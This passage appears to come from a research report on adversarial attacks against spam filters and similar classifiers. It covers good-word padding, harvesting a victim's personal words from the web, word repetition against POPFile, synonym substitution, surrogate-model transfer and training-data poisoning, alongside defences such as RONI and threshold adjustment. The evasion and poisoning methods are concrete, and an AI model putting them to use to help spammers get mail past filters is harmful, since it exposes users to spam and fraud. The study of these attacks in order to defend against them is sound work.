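Once Lowd and Meek took spam into account, the rankings for the two filters no longer agreed. The order from best to worst was Reuters, written English, spoken English and Usenet against naive Bayes, and exactly the reverse against maxent. Closeness to the victims' mail can't explain both rankings, because all eight results concern the same users' mail, and a corpus can't be both the closest to it and the farthest from it.

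The Reuters list may have worked better against naive Bayes, and the Usenet list against maxent, because the two filters treat rare words differently. Naive Bayes weighs each word separately, so a word that has appeared in only a few messages, all of them ham, still gets a sizeable negative weight. Maxent training keeps the weights of such words near zero and gives large weights to words that help it label many messages. The Usenet list contained only common words, because the public data covered just the 865 most frequent ones, and Lowd and Meek kept 250 of those. They took 1,000 words from the much larger vocabulary of each of the other corpora, so the Reuters list probably included many rarer words.

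Lowd and Meek didn't measure the distance between any corpus and the Hotmail messages. A fairer comparison would use lists of equal length with equally common words, and measure each source's distance from the users' ham and from their spam. The KL formula suggests that the difference between these two distances would predict the results better than the distance from ham alone, although the formula describes words drawn at random, and spammers choose their words.

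### What feedback from the filter adds

A spammer who can find out which messages get through can learn which words help them do so. In his second attack on POPFile, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody opens the message. He trained a second filter on the words that had and hadn't got through, and used it to find a small set of words that reliably got spam past the first. The method doesn't work if the user's mail program blocks remote images.

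Lowd and Meek needed fewer messages because they looked for the filter's threshold first. They started with a ham message and turned it into a spam message one word at a time until the label changed, which gave them a message just over the threshold. They then added single dictionary words to it, and any word that changed the label back to ham had to have a negative weight. A longer version of the search compares good words with bad ones to find the strongest.

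| Method | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maxent: words needed | Maxent: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam, but feedback helped the attacker much more against maxent. Its strongest good word provided 63% of the weight a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in naive Bayes. A spammer is unlikely to find such words without feedback, which is why maxent resisted public lists better.

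Accuracy on ordinary mail is also a poor guide to robustness in other filters. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2014 experiment in which the attacker knew the filter and added the most effective good words to spam. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were equally accurate before the attack, but logistic regression was more robust to it.

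Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many people share the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. On a shared service, the spammer can open an account and see how the filter labels the test messages. The spammer can't do this with a filter trained by one person, and so has to rely on something like web bugs and repeat the work for every victim.

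A surrogate corpus can greatly reduce the number of words a spammer has to test. Lowd and Meek suggest testing only the words with the highest and lowest frequency ratios, since most of the others have weights close to zero. In a related paper, *Adversarial Learning*, they tried to get single messages past the same kinds of filter with as few changes as possible. Searching only the 1,000 most frequent English words worked almost as well as searching all 23,000 in the dictionary. They also proved that a spammer can always get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of queries this takes grows only moderately with the number of words.

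Even a few dozen test messages could help a spammer choose a word list. A spammer with the four public corpora can't tell in advance which one suits the target filter, and against maxent the wrong choice means adding 735 words instead of 149. The spammer could probably find the right list by sending some messages padded from each and seeing which get through, without learning any word's weight.

### Looking up the victim's own words

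Paul Graham argued in 2002 that good-word attacks would fail because the most innocent words are personal. They are the names of a user's friends and family and terms from the user's work, which spammers have no way to learn. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, made the same argument about Graham-Cumming's experiment, which had turned up words such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. The words carried no weight in Peters's own filter.

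But many people leave such words in public. In the same discussion, Skip Montanaro pointed out that spammers already collected addresses from web pages and could collect unusual words from those pages at the same time. Graham-Cumming had tested this on himself and found that about 40% of the uncommon words near his email address online were "pure ham" to his filter. The method worked less well than feedback, but he considered it practical, and it required no test messages.

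This is a surrogate corpus for one person, and it supplies the rare, personal words that newsgroups and newswires lack. The only recorded test, though, was on a programmer who wrote a great deal online. A spammer would find little text to collect from someone who never posts in public.

Peters had occasionally seen a cruder version in real spam. The spammer replied to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list, kept the subject line and the full text, and added an advertisement. Such a message would almost certainly get past the filter. Peters thought this was a poor way to sell anything, because people who open what looks like a reply and find an advertisement are more likely to get angry than to buy. It also takes far more work than sending one message to millions of addresses.

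### One word repeated a thousand times

Unlike SpamBayes, POPFile counted every occurrence of a word in a message. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) showed that an attacker could exploit this with a single common word.

In one test, adding the word "one" 1,000 times to a real spam message made POPFile practically certain that the message was ham, though it had originally given the message a spam probability of 0.9998. The word was almost neutral, with a ham probability of 0.536 and a spam probability of 0.464, but POPFile counted that small difference every time the word appeared. On the logarithmic scale, each "one" lowered the score by 0.143, and the message had started only 8.7 above even odds, so about 61 copies would have been enough.

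For this attack, a surrogate corpus only has to supply one word that is even slightly more common in the victim's ham than in the victim's spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming checked the 100 most common English words that POPFile didn't already ignore, and found that 50% to 80% of them met this condition for several long-time users. They concluded that a spammer who picked one of these words at random would succeed 50% to 80% of the time. This estimate comes from counting words; they describe trying the attack itself on only four spam messages.

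If the user corrects the filter after it lets spam through, the correction poisons the filter. The researchers sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and reclassified each as spam after POPFile let it through. POPFile then blocked a short, friendly email that contained those words.

### Replacing words instead of adding them

Blocks of unrelated words can themselves reveal that a message is spam. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007) therefore replaced the message's spammy words with more innocent synonyms, keeping its length almost unchanged.

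To decide which words were spammy, they trained the learning component of SpamAssassin on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 ham messages from public archives, including the Enron mail. A program then looked up synonyms for each spammy word in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and chose one with a lower spam score. It tried to replace about 36 words per message. It found no synonym in 23% of cases, which is a serious problem for product names, and some replacements were odd, such as "weight passing results" in an advertisement for a slimming product.

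They tested 100 spam messages, with most of the headers removed, on three filters. The most aggressive settings, which also disguised some words by swapping letters for similar characters, had these effects:

| Filter | Original messages missed | Altered messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 |

DSPAM relied mainly on its learned word scores, and the attack more than doubled the number of spam messages the filter missed. SpamAssassin also checked links against lists of known spam sites, and in some cases one link was enough to block a message whatever its wording. The attack affected SpamAssassin's learning component more than its final decisions. The share of messages that received the component's highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%.

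Karlberger and colleagues recognised that the attack works only if different users' filters give words similar scores. To check this, they compared the 100 most frequent words in each month's spam during 2006. On average, 79% to 81% of one month's words, depending on the archive, were also in another month's top 100. This is good evidence that spam changes slowly, but it doesn't show that users' ham is similar, and a word's score depends on both spam and ham.

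The results for SpamAssassin may also overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers describe only one set of training mail for it, and they had used that set to choose the synonyms. Gmail was a harder test because the attacker had no access to its training mail or its methods. Substituting synonyms got eight more messages out of 100 past Gmail's filter.

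## When does an attack built on a stand-in classifier work on the real one?

Karlberger and colleagues used their own copy of SpamAssassin to choose synonyms, and some of the altered messages then got past Gmail. The copy served as a surrogate classifier, an imitation of the target filter. An attacker can read a surrogate's weights, test any number of messages on it without alerting anyone, and find which changes help most. Those changes work on the target filter only if it responds to them similarly.

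### Lowering the surrogate's score

Biggio and colleagues describe an evasion procedure that works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. The attacker collects legitimate and malicious samples and trains a stand-in classifier of the same type as the target. If the attacker can get the target's labels for these samples, they use those instead of the true labels, because the stand-in should copy the target's mistakes too.

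The attacker then takes a malicious sample, *x*⁰, and looks for an altered version, *x*, with the lowest possible surrogate score, *ĝ*(*x*). The altered version must stay within a set distance of the original, such as a maximum number of changed words, so that it still serves the attacker's purpose.

The search uses gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature, and each step moves the sample slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step exceeds the distance limit, the attacker moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted range. Some features, such as whether a word is in a message, can't change by small amounts, so the attacker makes the whole change, such as adding or removing a word, that best fits the gradient.

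A sample that barely crosses the surrogate's threshold may fail against the target if the target's threshold is slightly different. The attacker therefore keeps lowering the sample's score on the surrogate as far as the distance limit allows.

Descent can also lead to a sample unlike anything in the training data. The surrogate may give it a low score, but that score rests on no evidence, and the target may well disagree. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones:

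minimise over *x*: *ĝ*(*x*) − (λ / *n*) · Σ *k*( (*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h* )

The sum covers the attacker's *n* legitimate samples, *x*ᵢ. The function *k* is large when *x* is close to *x*ᵢ and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by *h*. The attacker chooses λ, the strength of the pull. A strong pull keeps the sample where both classifiers have plenty of training data, but it makes the route less direct and may require more changes.

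### A surrogate trained on 100 files

Biggio and colleagues tested the procedure on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords in a file's structure, much as a spam filter counts words. Each target was trained on 500 files, and each surrogate was trained on 100 other files from the same collection, labeled by the target. True labels gave similar results, because the targets made very few mistakes. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file but couldn't remove any, because that might corrupt the file.

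One of the targets was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does. An attacker who knew this target completely got almost every malicious file past it by adding five to ten keywords. Attackers with only the 100-file surrogate did slightly worse. The attack added the keyword with the most favorable weight until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next keyword.

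Neural networks resisted plain gradient descent much better than the linear SVM did. Their scores hardly changed around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Adding a pull towards legitimate files provided a direction and made the attack far more successful. The same pull hindered the attack on the linear SVM, because descent already worked there and moving towards legitimate files used up some of the changes the attacker could make.

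A surrogate trained on a fifth as much data as the target was enough here partly because there were so few features. An attacker can learn how roughly 100 keywords are used from a hundred files, but a hundred emails would contain only a small part of the vocabulary that a spam filter learns from 10,000. The attacker's files also came from the same collection as the target's, so the experiment tested the effect of a small sample but not of a different source.

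### When the surrogate points in slightly the wrong direction

For linear classifiers, simple geometry shows how much an imperfect surrogate weakens an attack. Suppose the target filter gives weights of −3 and −4 to two features that the attacker can increase by any amount. The surrogate gives them weights of 0 and −4 because its corpus contained no evidence about the first feature.

An attacker who knows the target's weights, 3 and 4, changes the two features in that ratio, which lowers the target's score by √(3² + 4²), or 5, per unit of distance. An attacker who has only the surrogate changes just the second feature, which lowers the score by 4 per unit. To lower the score by 10, the first attacker has to move the message 2 units and the second 2.5 units, or 1.25 times as far.

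The cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights gives the same answer:

cosine = (**w** · **ŵ**) / ( ‖**w**‖ ‖**ŵ**‖ ) = 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8

The target's weights are **w** and the surrogate's are **ŵ**. To lower the target's score by the same amount, a step along the surrogate's direction has to be 1 / cosine times as long as the best possible step, where the cosine is between **w** and **ŵ**. At a cosine of 0.5, the attacker needs a step twice as long. At 0, the step doesn't change the score, and at a negative cosine it makes the message look more like spam.

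An attacker can't calculate the cosine without the target's weights, but can compensate for a low one by making more changes than it takes to fool the surrogate. If the cosine is at least 0.5, it is enough to go twice as far as a fully informed attacker would need to. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* similarly recommends using samples that the surrogate misclassifies with maximum confidence, rather than those with the fewest changes, because confident mistakes are more likely to carry over to the target.

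A spammer usually counts added words rather than straight-line distance, and then the cosine can be misleading. Suppose the target has ten very good words, each with a weight of −3, and 10,000 weak words with weights of 0.3 or −0.3. The spammer can add ten words. The table compares two surrogates:

| Surrogate | Cosine with target | Fall in target's score from ten added words |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the ten strong words, unrelated to the target on the rest | 0.09 | 30 |
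| Right about the 10,000 weak words, with no weight on the ten | 0.95 | 3 |

The surrogate with the terrible cosine supports a perfect attack, because the spammer only needs to know which words are strongest.

### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

A filter with a curved boundary has no fixed weights, but over a small step its gradient plays the same part. On that basis, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives an approximate formula for how much an attack built on a surrogate increases the target's loss, a measure of how wrong the target is about a sample:

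increase in loss ≈ ε · *S* · *R*

The distance moved is ε. *S* is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. *R* is the alignment, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. With perfect knowledge *R* is 1, so *R* is the share of the fully informed attacker's gain that the surrogate preserves. (The formula assumes straight-line distance; other limits need a different measure of alignment.)

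High sensitivity and poor alignment can occur together. Lowd and Meek's maxent filter, for example, was more sensitive than their naive Bayes filter to the strongest good words, but public word lists aligned much less well with it.

A third factor, variability, depends only on the surrogate. It is how much the surrogate's loss at the attack point would change if the attacker retrained it on another sample from the same source. If the loss would change a lot, the weak spot the attacker found is probably a result of the particular sample, and the target is unlikely to share it.

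The researchers tested these ideas on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900 from the same source, using several learning algorithms. They also varied regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. For evasion, attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. These surrogates were more stable and better aligned with the targets, and they worked about as well when trained on a fifth of the data. An experiment with Android apps, in which the attacker could only add features to malicious apps, confirmed the main findings.

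Poisoning takes more computation than evasion because the attacker has to predict how the classifier will change. The attacker adds a candidate sample to the surrogate's training set, retrains, measures the error on clean samples, adjusts the candidate and repeats. In the digit experiments, the best surrogate was usually regularised about as strongly as the target, and alignment mattered more than variability. Some attacks planned on a surrogate did more damage than attacks planned on the target, probably because a smoother surrogate has fewer local optima where the search can get stuck.

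The dictionary attack on SpamBayes doesn't need a stand-in classifier, because adding more words almost never weakens the attack. But a spammer who can send only short messages could train a copy of SpamBayes on a surrogate corpus and use it to search for the best words. Whether those words also work against the victim's filter depends on where the corpus came from.

### Why more data can't make up for the wrong source

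Collecting more data corrects errors of chance in a surrogate's weights, but not errors that come from using a different source. Suppose that with unlimited data the surrogate would reach a cosine of *c* with the target, and that random sampling errors have a squared size of *r* relative to the weights. If those errors are unrelated to the weights, then

cosine = *c* / √(1 + *r*)

For many classifiers, *r* is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. The table assumes that *r* is 1 for 1,000 messages and that *c* is 1 for the victim's own source and 0.8 for a different one. For simplicity, it also assumes that the target's weights have no sampling error.

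| Surrogate messages | Same source: cosine | Same source: step needed | Different source: cosine | Different source: step needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.57 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.26 |

With 100,000 messages, an attacker who has mail from the same source as the victim's does almost as well as a fully informed one, but one with mail from elsewhere never gets below 1.25.

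Biggio and colleagues and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* both gave the attacker new samples from the target's own source, so their results belong in the "same source" columns. Because these samples differed from the target's data only by chance, finding out how similar a surrogate corpus must be for an attack to work requires tests with data from a different source.

### PDFrate and a separately collected set of files

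Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tested attacks built on a stand-in classifier against PDFrate, a public website that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, and its score was the share of the forest's 1,000 decision trees that voted "malicious". Its developers had described most of its features and published a list of the 10,000 files used to train one of its models, so the researchers could compare an attacker who had the real training data with one who didn't.

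For the second attacker, the researchers built a collection of the same size from malicious files uploaded to a virus-scanning service and legitimate files found through web searches. They removed four files that also appeared in PDFrate's training data.

An SVM trained on PDFrate's data correctly classified about 98.5% of the files in the new collection, but one trained on the new collection correctly classified only about 61% of PDFrate's files, when guessing would get about 50%. Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted this difference.

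The researchers then disguised 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training set, which should have been especially hard to get past it. They inserted content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted, which let them directly alter 68 of its 202 features. One attack used the gradient descent procedure of Biggio and colleagues on a surrogate SVM. The other made 30 versions of each malicious file, each copying the features of a different legitimate file, and submitted the version that a surrogate random forest scored as least suspicious.

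Nearly all the files scored 100% before the attack. These were the median scores afterwards:

| Attack | Attacker has other files | Attacker has PDFrate's training files |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on an SVM | about 33% | 29% |
| Copying legitimate files, chosen with a random forest | 37% | 28% |

The attacker with other files achieved roughly 90% of the reduction possible with the real training data. This is surprising, because an SVM trained on those other files classified PDFrate's files only a little better than chance. A likely explanation is that both attacks make a malicious file look like an ordinary document, with pages, fonts and images, and ordinary documents probably look much the same in any large collection.

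It also helped to keep modifying files until they were well past the surrogate's threshold. The surrogate SVM trained on other files classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as legitimate before the attacker changed them. An attacker who stopped as soon as a file crossed the threshold would have sent those files unaltered, and PDFrate would have caught them.

Training on the other files made the attack look more effective than it was. The surrogate forest trained on them gave the disguised files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When the surrogate was trained on PDFrate's own data, its median score was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. A spammer who tests changes on a surrogate corpus may therefore choose sensible ones and still greatly overestimate how well they will work.

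This is good evidence that a surrogate corpus need not match the target's data closely, but it comes from one pair of collections and one detector. Both collections contained documents from many people. A victim's personal mail is much more distinctive, and it includes words, such as a supplier's name, that have no obvious counterpart among PDF keywords.

### A different learning algorithm

Attacks on PDFrate worked almost as well when the stand-in classifier used a different algorithm. With the real training data, an SVM-based attack lowered the median score to 29%, while an attack using a random forest, as PDFrate does, lowered it to 28%. The two attacks also differed in method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, but it suggests that an attacker doesn't have to know exactly how a filter learns.

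*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* compares algorithms more systematically, with data from a single source. On the digit images, attacks built on most other classifiers easily fooled random forests. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack changed the tree's decision by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack altered nearly every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross a similar threshold in every tree.

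Random forests were much more robust on the Android data, where the attacker could add only a few features to each app and was unlikely to affect all the trees. Good-word attacks are similar because a spammer adds a limited number of words. A spam filter that uses a random forest might therefore resist an attack planned on naive Bayes better than the digit results suggest.

Whether poisoning carries over to the real classifier seems to depend on the algorithm. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, which tests spam filtering among other tasks, found that poisoned examples made for one algorithm can also harm another. In its digit-recognition experiments, however, random forests were fairly robust to poisoning, and so were neural networks when the attacker used a strongly regularised linear surrogate. This may be because such flexible classifiers can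 learn a few strange examples without changing how they treat the rest.

The dictionary attack should also work on any other filter that, like SpamBayes, scores words independently, even one trained on very different mail. A filter that doesn't score words independently may resist the attack even if the attacker has a perfect copy of its training data.

### Features the attacker can't see

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, distinguish four limits on an attacker, who may not know all the features, the algorithm or the training examples, and may be unable to change some features. They tested each limit separately, using either data from the same source as the target's data or part of the target's own training set.

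In one evasion experiment, researchers tried to make a neural network mistake one handwritten digit for another. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. The researchers then hid the edges of the images from the attacker, which removed about a third of the pixels in one test and nearly two thirds in another. The attack still usually fooled the attacker's stand-in classifier, but it hardly ever fooled the real one.

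Limited knowledge of the training data also made attacks less successful. An attacker with 80% of the target's training images, plus other images from the same source, succeeded only 19% of the time. This conflicts with Biggio and colleagues, who found that having far less data reduced an attacker's success only slightly.

The results probably differ because the attacks had different goals. Suciu and colleagues' attacker had to produce one particular wrong digit out of ten while changing few pixels, which left little room for error. Biggio and colleagues' attacker only had to make a malicious file look legitimate and could go well past the classifier's threshold. Evading a spam filter is more like the second task, so the 19% is probably too pessimistic for a spammer.

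Suciu and colleagues also tested a poisoning attack meant to get one malicious Android app accepted. The attacker adds some of the malicious app's features to harmless apps, which enter the training set labeled as harmless. When the attacker had full knowledge and used at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set, half of the attacks succeeded. When the surrogate included only 20% or 60% of the features, no more than 12% succeeded.

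For a spammer, missing data and missing features are largely the same problem. Suciu and colleagues give rare words as an example of features an attacker may not know, because these features are defined by examples the attacker can't see. If the name of the victim's accountant never appears in the surrogate corpus, the surrogate classifier has no weight for it.

Not knowing some of the real filter's words hurts a poisoner more than an evader. A rare word that the poisoner misses still counts as strong evidence of ham, while an evader who doesn't know a good word only misses a chance to lower the spam score. The evader's main difficulty is tokens in the spam itself that the stand-in can't score reliably, such as header tokens.

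More surrogate data can make poisoning less effective. When Suciu and colleagues used a similar attack on an image classifier, the attacker with more images did worse than the one with fewer. They think this happened because the attacker with more images more often built the poison from images missing from the target's training set. The poison seems to work best when the target has also trained on the images used to build it. The dictionary attack doesn't have this weakness, because it only adds to word counts.

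### Images from Bing and Google

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) combined different data sources with other kinds of mismatch between the surrogate and the real classifier. They became interested in the problem while testing commercial classifiers, when they realised they had no idea what data to train a surrogate on. They point out that even in hate speech research, where data are public, a classifier trained on one collection often does badly on another because researchers gathered the two in different ways.

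One study tested this on images. For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, it used one collection of 10,000 images from Bing searches and another of the same size from Google searches. The attacker and target could have the same or different image collections, network designs, and proportions of the two classes, giving eight combinations. Across about 13,000 tests, every kind of mismatch made attacks noticeably less effective.

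Two search engines are fairly similar sources, and Alecci and colleagues probably made the two image collections more alike by removing duplicates, drawings and wrongly labeled images from both by the same rules. A spammer and a victim don't filter their mail by shared rules, and their collections are likely to differ more. The study also used only two sources per task, so it can't show how quickly attacks weaken as the sources become less similar.

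*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies this scheme to detectors of faked images and video, keeping the classes balanced and varying only the data and the network design. The paper assumes that real attackers normally have different data from the target's. Neither study involves email, where the vocabulary changes from one source to the next.

Alecci and colleagues found that a difference in class proportions could greatly weaken an attack. This difference should matter less for simple spam filters. The word scores in SpamBayes hardly depend on the proportion of spam in a mailbox. A naive Bayes filter that accounts for this proportion would score every message about 2.2 higher in a mailbox with 90% spam than in one with 50%. In the earlier four-word example, adding the word "Lindqvist", which has a weight of −2.30, would offset that increase.

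## Which defences still work when the attacker has a similar corpus?

Some defences, such as keeping the training mail private or hiding the filter's decisions, depend on what the attacker doesn't know. They become less effective as the attacker's surrogate corpus gets closer to the victim's mail. Defences that measure a message's effect on the filter, or adjust the filter after an attack, can work even against a well-informed attacker, though the attacker can still use a surrogate corpus to test attacks against them.

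### What a private vocabulary protects

A filter that trains on one person's mail learns names and project titles that outsiders rarely guess. An evader can't pad spam with words they don't know, and the words a poisoner misses keep the scores of legitimate mail low. In the earlier example of an email with twelve rare words, the attack failed when the attacker missed six. If the attacker had missed only five, the email would have scored about 0.23 and the filter would have labelled it unsure.

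A private vocabulary protects only the messages that contain enough of it. Any large word list contains the words in a plain English note. The most common of those words are hard to poison, but not because they are secret.

Personal training also has a drawback, because each word's spam score rests on fewer messages. Suppose a personal filter has trained on 500 ham and 500 spam messages, and a client's name appears in one of the ham messages. Ten attack messages containing the name raise its score from 0.25 to 0.87.

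Pooling many people's mail protects words that many users share, but a word that matters to only one user is safe only if the attacker doesn't think of it. Suppose a hundred users share a filter trained on 500,000 ham and 500,000 spam messages, and only one user hears from a certain supplier, whose name appears in ten ham messages. An attacker who sends 101 messages containing the name raises its spam score to about 0.91, although the attack makes up only 0.01% of the training mail.

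Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one, and they assume that attackers often know something about the training data, such as its distribution. A designer who follows this approach would treat a private vocabulary as extra protection, not as the main defence.

### Hiding the filter's answers

Nelson lists ways to keep attackers from finding out which messages get through, such as suppressing bounce messages and delivery notices and blocking remote images. A defender could also send the attacker false feedback. He thinks closing every feedback channel is probably impossible in most settings.

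Another defence is to make the filter's answers unreliable. Lowd and Meek point out that if a filter gives wrong answers at a fixed rate, the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. If 10% of the answers are wrong, sending each test message five times and taking the majority gives the right answer 99% of the time. The attacker needs five times as many tests, but the filter misfiles a tenth of users' mail. Adding errors only to borderline messages harms users less, but the attacker can then infer from the errors that a message is near the threshold.

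Hiding the filter's feedback doesn't affect a spammer who never sends test messages. Lowd and Meek's best public word list required none, so a surrogate corpus can partly replace that feedback. Public text can also hide the attack. If a filter looks for lists of unrelated words, Lowd and Meek note that a spammer can search the internet for ordinary paragraphs that are rich in the right words and add those instead.

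A defender's random choices are easier to keep secret than the training data, because an attacker can't learn them from a similar corpus. Nelson describes Anagram, a network intrusion detector that tests randomly chosen parts of each packet separately, so an attacker has to make every part look normal, not just the packet as a whole. A spam filter that scored random portions of a message could similarly catch an advertisement with a block of good words at the end, though a spammer could respond by mixing the good words into the advertisement.

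### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much harm a message would do if the filter trained on it. In their initial version, the defender does the following for each candidate message:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 for validation. Half of the mail is spam.
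2. Train a filter on the 20 messages and see how it labels the 50.
3. Add the candidate to the 20, train again, and see how the labels change.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results. If the candidate makes the filter mislabel too much mail, leave it out of the real training set.

This defence was tested on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by an average of at least 6.8 out of about 25. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between these figures would have caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

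A single message has a visible effect because the training set contains only 20 messages. Most words in a new email don't appear in those messages, so SpamBayes gives them a score of 0.5 and ignores them. One dictionary message raises the score of every such word it contains to 0.75. It also raises the score of a word that had appeared in one of the ten ham messages from 0.25 to 0.48, so SpamBayes stops counting that word as evidence of ham. An ordinary spam message has the same effect on far fewer words.

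A better surrogate corpus doesn't help the attacker get past Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which rejects training messages that make the filter less accurate on a set of validation messages. A word list that is closer to the victim's mail covers more of the words in the validation messages, so it does more damage in the test and is easier to catch. An attacker might avoid this by splitting the list across shorter messages until each does no more harm than ordinary spam, and could find the right size by running RONI on a surrogate corpus. The attack would then need many more messages.

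Nelson's thesis reports larger tests. Each used an inbox of about 1,000 messages, from which Nelson drew three pairs of training and validation sets, with 100 messages in each set. He also replaced the fixed cutoff with one based on 50 known messages, rejecting a candidate if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than their median effect. RONI rejected every dictionary message, all of which had effects more than five standard deviations from the median. The filter went back to labeling 95% of ham correctly, whichever word list the attacker had used.

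RONI makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking. It rejected 2.8% of normal ham and 3.1% of normal spam. With RONI, the filter labeled 95% of ham correctly, down from 97%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Nelson suggests that some ordinary messages harm the filter more than they help it.

RONI also takes a lot of computation, because the defender must train and compare several filters for each candidate. Nelson also worries that it may slow learning. A new kind of spam may look unlike earlier spam and somewhat like ham, so RONI may reject it even though the user labelled it correctly.

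RONI probably works much less well if the training mail already contains attack messages. If 1% of that mail consists of dictionary messages, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The test filter is then already damaged, so adding another dictionary message does little further harm.

### Why focused attacks got through

In the initial experiments, RONI couldn't distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary mail. A focused attack harms one message that hasn't arrived yet, and the validation messages may have few of its distinctive words. In the thesis, where attack mail made up 1% of the training set, RONI helped a little:

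| Share of the target's tokens known | Target labeled ham, without RONI | Target labeled ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI caught more of the attack messages when the attacker knew more about the target's mail. It removed 7% of them when the attacker knew 10% of the target's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Nelson thinks this is because a longer list of correctly guessed words overlaps more with other mail. Removing a quarter of the copies would hardly weaken an attack, so RONI probably caught nearly all the copies in some attacks and almost none in others.

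With RONI in place, knowing more than half of the target message's words no longer helped the attacker keep the message from being labeled ham. It still increased the share of targets labeled spam, from 20% when the attacker knew half of the words to 66% when the attacker knew them all.

A defender who knows which messages matter could do better. A company expecting bids for a contract could put last year's bids in the validation set, so that an attack on the usual wording of a bid would show up in the test. The validation set would still lack the names of new bidders.

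The validation set is also a surrogate corpus, because it stands in for mail that the defender hasn't received yet. The same difficulty comes up in network security, where Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, which writes rules for blocking computer worms. As Nelson describes it, the attacker scans the network so that Autograph treats the attacker's machine as infected. The machine then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests, and Autograph learns a rule that blocks those requests for everyone.

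One defence is to test each new rule on a collection of normal traffic and discard any rule that blocks too much of it. Chung and Mok's 2007 paper on these attacks is subtitled "Does a Corpus Really Help?" A corpus should help against rules that block common requests. But if a rule blocks a type of request that makes up one in 10,000, a random collection of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. A collection from last month also can't contain a page that went online this morning. An attacker who knows roughly what the defender's collection contains can target requests that are missing from it.

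### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If every score rose by a similar amount, most ham would still score lower than most spam, and the defender could separate them by moving the thresholds. Nelson and colleagues tested this idea. They trained SpamBayes on half of the training mail, scored the other half, and calculated the following for each possible threshold *t*:

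*g*(*t*) = spam below *t* / (spam below *t* + ham above *t*)

They set the lower threshold where *g* was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95. (They also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which gives a narrower range for "unsure".)

With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labeled ham as spam, however large the dictionary attack, and it labeled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it labeled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the training mail.

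The formula sets the upper threshold at the point where there are 19 spam messages below it for every ham message above it. Suppose the half used for scoring contains 2,500 spam messages, and the attack has pushed ham scores so high that 100 ham messages remain above the threshold. Then 1,900 of the spam messages must be below it, so a filter that protects ham this way fails to catch most of the spam.

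This is safer than losing real mail in a spam folder, but the user has to look through nearly all the spam, which is much of what the dictionary attacker wanted. The defence is unlikely to work against a focused attack, because that attack changes the score of one future message, while the thresholds depend on all the other mail.

### Retraining against good words

Lowd and Meek considered different responses to good-word attacks and found only frequent retraining effective. Once spammers overuse a good word, a retrained filter stops treating it as a sign of legitimate email.

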